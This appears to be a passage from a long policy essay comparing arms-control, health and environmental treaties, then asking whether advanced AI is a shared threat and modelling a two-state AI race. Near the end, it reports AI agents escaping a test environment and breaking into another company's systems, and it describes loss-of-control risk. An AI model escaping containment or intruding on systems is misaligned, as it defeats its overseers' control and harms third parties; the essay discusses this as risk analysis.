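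The dispute also contributed to the failure of the NPT's latest review conference, where members assess the treaty and agree on next steps. The four-week conference ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed text. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites.

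The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Viet's judgment seems too strong for now. The treaty stays in force whether or not a conference agrees on a text. Because these texts need consensus, one or two governments can block what all the others support. But repeated failure makes it harder for members to respond to new problems.

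Many countries without nuclear weapons have a different complaint, that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. Some of them negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021 and now has 75 committed countries. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on December 4, 2026. The treaty is active and has loyal members, but it has not removed any weapons because no nuclear-armed state has joined.

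### What inspections give away

Countries often refuse inspections even when they would gain from an agreement. Coe and Vaynman explain this by what they call the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show a rival what to attack. Refusal is usually explained by a wish to cheat, but a country that intends to keep its promises can also have good reason to keep inspectors out.

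In their model, monitoring deters cheating if it makes the expected loss from cheating at least as large as the expected gain. Suppose a country that works secretly on a weapon for a year has a one-in-ten chance of finishing it. In arbitrary units, the weapon is worth 120 and the year's work costs 2, so the expected gain is 12 − 2 = 10. The agreement's benefits are worth 20, and the country loses them if it finishes the weapon, which then becomes public, or if monitors discover the unfinished work. If *p* is the chance that monitors discover unfinished work, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). This reaches 10 when *p* is about 44 percent, so monitoring can deter cheating without being perfect.

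Now suppose spies and satellites would discover only 30 percent of secret work. The country would have to admit inspectors to raise that to at least 44 percent, and they would also learn other things, such as where its air defenses are weak. If a rival would be tempted to attack only when inspections were thorough enough to catch more than 60 percent of cheating, any level between 44 and 60 percent would suit both sides. If the temptation started at 35 percent, no level would suit both, so there would be no agreement.

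The size of the gap depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on making plutonium and enriched uranium can be checked by inspecting a few large, slow-working plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs would be much harder to check, because the work is quick, needs little space and resembles tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors might have to search military bases across the country. The IAEA's focus on material therefore makes sense. The model also suggests that a limit of a hundred weapons is easier to verify than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a country whose rival has a hundred.

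It also implies that a weapon's value alone cannot prevent an agreement. Inspections could in principle be thorough enough to deter cheating on even a very tempting weapon, provided they revealed nothing beyond whether a state was complying. On this view, the Baruch Plan was so difficult because the atomic bomb's value meant that deterring cheating would take more inspection than the secretive Soviet Union could safely allow.

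Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreements covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit arms that each could monitor on its own. They accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought inspectors would learn little else, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles.

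Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam. This fear was reasonable, since American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services. But the obstruction made Iraq look guilty, and in 2002 American analysts concluded, with almost no direct evidence, that it was still pursuing such weapons. The United States invaded the next year.

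The trade-off was probably not Saddam's only motive. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had wanted to hide Iraq's weakness from Iran. This explanation also depends on what inspections would have revealed, but to a different enemy.

Iran now makes the same argument. In a statement to IAEA members in November 2026, it said there was no solid guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". The United States sits on the board that receives the agency's findings, and it has been at war with Iran since February. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities have been hit in this war too, although The Jerusalem Post reports no major American or Israeli strikes on them since 2025. A government that was hiding uranium would also have reason to make this argument,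 and outsiders cannot tell whether Iran is hiding any without the inspections it refuses. They had the same problem with Iraq.

The theory is less helpful in explaining what happens after a country is caught cheating. In the model, a rival that detects cheating will punish it. Under a treaty with 190 members, punishment usually depends on the Security Council, whose members may disagree, and it can harm the countries that carry it out. Better inspections would not have solved this enforcement problem in North Korea.

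### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no international body checks whether they comply. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, and then built the largest biological weapons program in history while belonging to it. Much of the work took place in institutes that posed as civilian drug and vaccine research centers. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other countries no way to investigate. The program's real size became clear only after a senior scientist defected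 to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

Inspectors might not have settled the matter. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the institutes and saw huge fermenters and chambers for explosive tests. They suspected these were for weapons, but their hosts insisted the work was for vaccines and defense, and the visitors could not prove otherwise.

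*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation for why such facilities are so hard to police. It describes dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, by two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely and deeply the technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine it more closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated into other military or civilian work, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to verify because satellites can see them and the silos have no other use. Biotechnology is much harder. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, gives the example of a fermenter that can produce beer, vaccines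 or biological agents, in a building that may also contain valuable trade secrets.

Governments tried to add inspections anyway. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required members to declare important laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch determined cheats but would put business secrets and its defensive research at risk. The other countries did not go ahead without it. This fits the theory well, but disagreements about export controls were also an obstacle. Some countries saw the controls as protection against weapons programs, while others saw them as a barrier to their own development.

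States are still negotiating how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the August 2026 talks, the second-to-last round before a review conference in 2027. Delegates made progress on a body that would follow new science, but remained deeply divided over the transfer of materials and technology. Verification was also on the agenda, and they had five negotiating days left to finish.

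The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. That has some value, because a country that wants them has to work in secret. But nobody can say how many members comply, and the worst known violation lasted almost two decades. The United States had renounced its program in 1969, before the convention existed, so some of the later restraint had other causes.

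### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention found ways to make inspections of the chemical industry acceptable. The theory might seem to predict that inspections would fail there too, because the industry is also large, full of trade secrets and able to make weapons. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by danger and civilian usefulness. Nerve agents, which have almost no peaceful use, face the tightest limits, while common industrial chemicals mostly require declarations and occasional visits.

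Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Once the inspectors arrive in the country, the host has up to 108 hours before it must let them into the site, and it can cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Traces of a nerve agent are much harder to remove in that time than documents. The rules are meant to give inspectors the evidence they need while letting the host protect its other secrets.

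Inspections also work better for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because an army needs tons of chemical agent, while a biological program can grow its supply from a single vial.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave industry a reason to support it by restricting trade in some chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol does. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. The convention now has 193 members, according to Wasil and colleagues.

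Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. No other treaty has verifiably eliminated a declared stockpile of this kind on such a scale. Giving up the weapons was easier than it sounds, because they were old, dangerous to store and of little use to countries that had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. The depots also held few other secrets, so inspectors could watch the destruction without learning much else.

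The inspectors had less success with undeclared weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over this attack and the chemical believed to have killed opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports.

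No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even in that case. A government that asks for one may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will have helped clear the country it accused.

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened to bomb the country, and Russia helped arrange a deal in which Syria joined the convention and gave up its chemical weapons. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tons by June 2014. Without the threat of force, Syria would probably have kept its weapons.

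But President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. Chlorine attacks continued, and in April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Later that year Russia used its Security Council veto to end the international investigation into who was responsible. OPCW members then voted to let the organization identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step got the government to disclose its remaining weapons.

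Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities began to cooperate. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

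## Which conditions explain the difference, and how strong is the evidence?

All three weapons treaties deal with human-made threats, but their results differ widely, so whether a threat is natural or human-made can't fully explain the difference. The table below shows how far each institution met eight conditions around the time governments set it up or proposed it. It also covers the smallpox eradication campaign, current preparations for pandemics, and climate policy. "Low cost" counts lost military power as well as money. A dash means the task did not require the condition.

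| Case | Natural threat | Cheap substitute | Hazard monitoring | Verification | Few decisive actors | Penalty for staying out | Payment for poorer states | Low cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary defense | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | No | – | Yes | Active, but no real deflection yet |
| Smallpox eradication | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disease eradicated |
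| Pandemic preparedness | Mostly | – | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Fragile |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Phase-out almost complete |
| Climate treaties | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Cuts far too small |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Declared stocks destroyed |
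| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Slower spread of the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | In force, with one huge violation |
| Atomic plan of 1946 | No | No | No | Planned | Yes | No | No | No | Never began |

Several entries are judgment calls. For example, China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of the world's greenhouse gases, but the other countries emit enough to cause dangerous warming by themselves. The Montreal Protocol gets a "yes" for payments although its fund came three years after the treaty.

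### Smallpox and pandemics

Comparing smallpox with pandemics is a good test of whether a natural threat is enough to make an institution durable, because both come from viruses and the World Health Organization (WHO) has led the work on both.

WHO stepped up its smallpox campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly two-thirds of it paid by the countries that still had the disease. The vaccine was cheap, and its freeze-dried form survived tropical heat. Smallpox had no animal host, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, without having to reach the whole population.

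The lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum that present Barrett's trade game also include a model of smallpox with invented numbers. Routine vaccination is worth 10 to a country. Eliminating the disease at home while it survives abroad is worth only 8, because the last cases are expensive to prevent and the country still has to vaccinate against imported ones. If every country eliminates the disease, the value to each rises to 13, because they can all stop vaccinating. So a country gains by eliminating the disease if all the others do, and loses if even one doesn't.

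Eradicating a disease hardly requires penalties, because a country that trusts the others to eliminate it already wants to do the same. A poor country may still lack the money, but rich countries had a good reason to help with smallpox. In the late 1960s the United States no longer had the disease but was still spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine against it.

The quality of the vaccine explains the success against smallpox better than the disease's natural origin does. WHO also tried to eradicate malaria, an equally natural threat, and gave up in 1969. There was no malaria vaccine, and mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticides.

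Pandemic preparedness is harder to sustain because it never ends. Governments have to pay every year to guard against a disease that may not appear for decades. Countries' interests can also conflict during an outbreak. The country where it starts may hide it to avoid travel bans, and rich countries may buy up the first vaccines. The threat is mostly natural, but it also includes biological weapons, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats pandemic prevention and the ban on those weapons as parts of a single legal regime.

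In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of negotiations. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* describes it as "soft" law and warns that most tools for monitoring preparedness are voluntary or rely on self-reporting. Governments' yearly self-assessments are easy to manipulate, and few countries use the voluntary outside reviews. *Navigating Hurdles* describes one proposal for stronger incentives, which would have tied preparedness to the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of national economies, but the agreement contains nothing like it.

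The negotiators also put off the hardest bargain. Countries that provide samples of dangerous viruses want a guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies make from them. Governments left the terms to an annex and decided that the agreement could not open for signature until they had adopted the annex. Research so far is of little help in judging the result. *Global Health Governance and the WHO Pandemic Agreement* reviewed 52 documents, of which 30 were commentaries, perspectives or viewpoints and only one was a case study.

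The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, left in January 2026. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examined withdrawals between 1815 and 2014. It found that losing one member often made no difference to how long an organization survived, but several departures raised the risk that it would cease to exist. When the dominant power in a region left, the remaining members sometimes responded with reforms that strengthened the organization. On this evidence WHO will probably survive, but it may do its job worse because it has lost a large part of its income.

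### Climate change

Even good monitoring of a hazard does not guarantee an adequate response. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, and few hazards have a better record. Yet governments have not cut emissions as much as their own goals require.

Cost is the most obvious difference from ozone. CFCs were a small part of the economy, whereas coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. For most of the history of climate negotiations, the alternatives were more expensive. Solar power became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and the early 2020s, and it then spread quickly even in countries with weak climate commitments. This suggests that a cheap substitute can achieve much of what a treaty is meant to achieve, but steel, cement and aviation still have no equally cheap alternative.

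The climate treaties also lacked effective penalties. A country that missed its target under the Kyoto Protocol was supposed to make deeper cuts later, but it could avoid them by leaving, as Canada did in 2012. The United States never ratified Kyoto. It joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, but its latest withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. Neither treaty restricts trade with non-members. In 2026, the European Union began applying its carbon price to some imports, including steel and cement, but this was not part of a treaty.

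The climate treaties had neither cheap substitutes nor trade penalties, so their history can't show which of the two mattered more. Judging by Barrett's models, penalties could have worked if they cost a country more than it saved by staying out. But the more expensive the emissions cuts, the harsher the penalties have to be, and the less likely governments are to agree to them.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

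None of the eight conditions is both necessary and sufficient. For each one, some institution worked without it or struggled despite having it.

| Condition | Worked without it | Struggled despite it | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural threat | Montreal Protocol | Pandemic preparedness | Helpful |
| Cheap substitute | Montreal Protocol at first, for most uses | Illegal use of CFC-11, despite legal alternatives | Helpful at the start, probably necessary to finish a phase-out |
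| Hazard monitoring | Chemical Weapons Convention | Climate treaties | Helpful |
| Verification | Planetary defense | Non-Proliferation Treaty in North Korea | Probably necessary when a secret violation would be dangerous |
| Few decisive actors | Smallpox eradication | Atomic plan of 1946 | Helpful |
| Penalty for staying out | Smallpox eradication | Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria did not join until 2013 | Helpful against free riding |
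| Payment for poorer states | Planetary defense | Climate treaties, though the sums were disputed | Necessary when poorer states must act and can't or won't pay |
| Low cost | None | The 2005 asteroid search goal, which Congress did not fund | Closest to necessary |

Low cost fits the cases best, but partly because it is the vaguest condition. Destroying chemical weapons cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and the table lists this as partly low cost only because the weapons had little military value left. Once an institution is known to have succeeded, it is usually possible to find some sense in which its cost was low. A more precise condition is that the governments whose participation was essential expected to gain more than they gave up. The United States expected this from the Montreal Protocol, but neither side did in the 1946 negotiations over atomic energy.

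The conditions can also replace one another. Planetary defense needs no penalty for free riders because the United States is willing to pay. The Montreal Protocol needed both penalties and payments because no single country could protect the ozone layer. Extra time can partly replace money. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes how the treaty now divides developing countries into two groups, with schedules based on how much they rely on the chemicals.

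The important question in each case is therefore why a government might refuse to join or cheat, and whether the institution removes that reason. The reason may be a lack of money, a wish to free ride or fear of a rival, and a remedy for one does little about the others. For example, payments would not have persuaded Stalin to let foreign inspectors search for uranium.

### Evidence from larger samples

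Statistical studies cover many more institutions, but few of those institutions dealt with humanity-wide risks. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes the broadest study, which they published with colleagues in 2022. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. About 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the original studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to child labor, the team converted their results to a common statistical scale.

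Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, which the researchers defined as providing for specific consequences, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except in trade and finance.

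That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding about enforcement therefore depends on two treaties. Because the data contain no security treaty with enforcement, they cannot show whether enforcement would help one. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement, but Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked equally well without it.

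Selection may also make strict enforcement look more effective than it is, if governments agree to it only when they already intend to comply. Strict enforcement can also keep countries out. Across 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000, countries were less likely to ratify those with specific obligations, clear monitoring and enforcement, and formal ways to settle disputes. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by making it costly to stay out as well as to break the rules.

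The finding on oversight and transparency does not show that verification is useless either. An inspector's report is unlikely to change much if violations have no consequences. The study would also be poorly suited to measuring how much nuclear inspections reassure a country's neighbors.

Two of the study's other results fit the ozone case less well. Treaties negotiated by small groups tended to do better, and effects measured soon after signing were larger than those measured later. More than 50 countries took part in the conference that produced the Montreal Protocol, though only 24 signed it there, and the treaty became much more effective as more countries joined and its limits tightened.

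*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* uses three requirements for global health treaties, which Hoffman had earlier proposed with John-Arne Røttingen, to explain why a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad had changed so little. The requirements are incentives that match the members' interests, institutions that promote compliance or punish violations, and well-funded groups that push for action. Four years after WHO adopted the code, most of the officials and experts interviewed in four rich countries could name no significant policy change that had resulted from it. The usual list of conditions leaves out the third requirement, organized supporters. The Montreal Protocol had such supporters in the companies that had switched to new chemicals.

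#### How often organizations die or stall

Other studies measure whether institutions survive. Of 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them lasted less than two decades. Their work did not always end, since successors replaced 61 of them and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Well-known organizations are less likely to disappear, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major ones that have done so since 1815.

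Some types of organization survive much better than others. In a survival analysis, which estimates how a feature such as membership changes the risk of death in any given year, regional organizations in Europe were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and scientific and technical organizations had some of the lowest death rates. Security organizations were the most likely to close without a replacement, often during wars or other upheavals. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

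These results fit the survival of the asteroid and ozone institutions, which are global and depend heavily on science. But they don't show that wide membership protects an organization, because successful organizations also attract more members. They also don't cover the 1946 plan, because it never produced an organization to include in the data.

Survival is a low standard. In the 2018 study that introduced the idea of "zombie" organizations, Gray classified 70 economic organizations from 1948 to 2013. An organization counted as dead if a standard yearbook listed it as inactive or left it out. For active organizations, Gray compared trade among members with the amount a common economic model predicts from their wealth, distance and shared language, and counted those whose members traded less than predicted as zombies. About 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies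 and 10 percent were dead.

Gray attributes the difference mainly to the quality of the staff and their freedom to act. The Caribbean Community, a trade organization, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when the members chose it. As the city became poorer and more violent, the organization struggled to fill senior posts. Gray's explanation is a useful addition to the eight conditions, since even a well-designed treaty needs competent people to run it. However, the test is rough, because trade can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the organization, and the sample contains no bodies that deal with catastrophic risks.

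### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

In experiments, unlike in case studies or treaty statistics, researchers can change one condition and keep the others the same. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten about avoiding a catastrophe. Each student received €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05, less than even the cheaper chips cost. But if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15.

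Before buying anything, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Neither was binding.

In some groups the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, so a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought 135 chips between them, the tenth could save €6 by buying none, but would lose €15 in the catastrophe and €0.75 in payments from the pool. So anyone who trusted the others wanted to contribute.

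In other groups the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This uncertainty brought back the free-rider problem, because a chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group, but only €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the payment from the pool.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much they stood to lose made no difference. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided it, and their pools averaged fewer than 80 chips. Most of their members contributed less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of the players who knew the threshold kept their pledges or gave more.

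*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then examined how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. The chip costs the buyer €0.95 after the payment from the pool. In theory, then, cooperation can last if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

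| Where the threshold could be | Width of the range | Groups out of 10 that were sure to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 0 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the 140 to 160 game, no group avoided it, even though the range had been narrowed from 100 chips to 20. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it becomes quite precise.

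Barrett argues that when the threshold is clear, the prospect of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement, because everyone suffers if anyone cheats. Smallpox was close to this situation, since every country knew that the campaign had to reach zero cases. The climate threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could become unstable anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a range the atmosphere has already entered. The ozone negotiators had no sharp threshold either and relied on trade restrictions, which Barrett and Dannenberg recommend when the threat of catastrophe is too uncertain to enforce an agreement.

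The experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect within the game than of what governments will do. The students were equals, played for a few euros and had to find a common plan in one round. Governments differ in wealth and vulnerability, which should make even a known threshold harder to act on. But they can meet for decades, revise their promises and introduce penalties. In related experiments, groups coped better with uncertainty when members shared the burden fairly and showed early that they were willing to contribute.

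### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison table covers only nine cases, but its eight conditions could combine in 256 ways even if every answer were a plain yes or no, so the table alone can't separate their effects. The order of events within a case is better evidence. For example, the order in which South Korea, China and India joined the Montreal Protocol is more direct evidence that penalties and payments mattered than a column of yeses in the table.

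Hindsight is a second reason for caution, because it makes outcomes look more certain than they were. In 1963 Kennedy expected many more nuclear powers than appeared, and a writer at that time might have listed good reasons why any non-proliferation treaty would fail. One safeguard is to rely on judgments made before the outcome was clear. These include the consultants' warning in 1946 that inspections alone would not control the bomb, and the American estimate in 1988 that ozone protection would be worth far more than it cost. They exclude the claim that CFCs were always easy to replace, which was made in hindsight.

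The institutions also partly created some of these conditions. The Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to finish developing substitutes, and the smallpox campaign built much of the surveillance it needed. Counting these as conditions for success can confuse cause and effect. To reduce this problem, the comparison table describes each case at its start, when, for example, only some CFC uses had a good replacement. Some of the problem remains, since governments may have set up these institutions partly because they expected the tools to improve. But if institutions can help create the conditions they need, governments may not have to wait for every condition before they act.

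The hardest objection to answer is that the ozone problem was unusually easy. A reply to an anniversary post by Dlal on the Effective Altruism Forum called it "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading precedent for harder ones. The reply cited a concentrated industry, few factories and simple substitution.

The points about the industry are correct, and those conditions, together with the very large health benefits, made ozone depletion a far easier problem than climate change. The point about substitution is mostly hindsight, since most uses of CFCs still had no finished replacement in 1987.

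Even an easy problem can go unsolved if each country does better by leaving the work to others. Cheap substitutes would not have stopped countries from making CFCs for export as long as CFCs were cheaper, and Chinese foam makers went back to using CFC-11 even though legal alternatives had been available for years. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that penalties and payments can keep countries cooperating when the cost of change is moderate. It is much weaker evidence that they would work for technologies central to an economy or to military power.

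## Is advanced AI a threat that governments share?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is becoming central to economies and armies, so it is among the technologies for which the ozone case offers the least guidance. But it could also harm everyone, including the country that builds it. Whether governments face a common danger or a contest depends partly on which AI risk they consider.

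### Three kinds of risk

| Risk | Example | Who could gain | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them | Nobody, once it happens | An asteroid in its effects, CFCs in its cause |
| Misuse by small groups | Terrorists use AI to develop a biological weapon | The attackers, but hardly any government | Mostly an asteroid |
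| Use by one state against another | A state uses AI to disable a rival's defenses | The state that is ahead | The atomic bomb |

Losing control of an advanced AI system would harm the country that built it along with all the others. The threat would come from people pursuing something valuable, and in that respect it is closer to CFCs than to an asteroid. CFC makers profited from a product that damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone.

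In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. This was a small-scale warning, and people could still investigate the breach and repair the damage. They would not be able to do so after the loss of control that worries researchers most.

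Misuse by small groups is the easiest of these risks for governments to oppose together, since a pandemic started by terrorists would spread to allies and rivals alike. Even so, governments disagree about remedies. China promotes open-source models, which anyone can download, and a developer cannot recall a downloaded model if it proves dangerous. Cybercrime is less clearly a shared threat, because a government may tolerate criminals who mostly attack its rivals.

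AI in the hands of a rival state is most like nuclear weapons. A lead in AI could help a country win a war, steal secrets or dominate markets at its rivals' expense. But all sides could lose if automated weapons turned a crisis into a war.

A single AI model can pose all three risks. A government that builds such a model to get ahead of a rival also accepts some chance of losing control of it, and exposes everyone else to that danger.

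### A race between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows when that chance is worth taking. Two states each decide whether to race toward very powerful AI or refrain. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, their advantages cancel out. Each racer also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100.

| What the states do | Average payoff if *p* is 5% | Average payoff if *p* is 15% |
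|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races | 5 for the racer, −15 for its rival | −5 for the racer, −25 for its rival |
| Both race | −10 each | −30 each |

At 5 percent, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival refrains, racing brings 5 instead of 0, and if the rival races, it brings −10 instead of −15. So both race and get −10, although both would have got 0 by refraining. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 percent, refraining is better in both cases, so neither state races and no treaty is necessary.

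The switch comes at 10 percent. Racing always improves a state's position by 10 and always costs it an extra 100*p* in expected damage, and the two are equal when *p* is 10 percent. (The example simply adds the two states' probabilities, which slightly overstates the danger when both race.)

The result changes if a second racer adds no danger. That could happen if the risk comes only from the most advanced system, as *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 15 percent when both states race, each gets −15 instead of −30, and the other payoffs stay the same. Refraining is still better if the rival refrains (0 against −5). But if the rival races, racing is now better (−15 against −25), because a state that refrains falls behind without making catastrophe less likely.

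This is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to refrain only if it expects the other to. A state should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is at least 10 percent divided by *p*. That threshold is two in three when *p* is 15 percent, one in two when it is 20 percent, and one in five when it is 50 percent.

Governments may also disagree about *p*. Suppose one believes it is 15 percent, the other believes it is 5 percent, and a second racer adds no danger. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one then races too, because it believes staying out would leave it behind without making anyone safer. One skeptical government is enough to start a race, so preventing one depends on both the size of the danger and agreement about it.

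The 10 percent line in the example is the value of winning divided by the harm of the catastrophe, so it changes with the values a government assigns to each. A government that put the harm of human extinction at 1,000 would stop racing above 1 percent. If it instead put the value of winning at 50, it would race up to 50 percent.

### What the formal models find

Economists and philosophers have built more realistic versions of this game, and they disagree about how likely restraint is.

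The best-known early model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is pessimistic. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI works safely, so a caution of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

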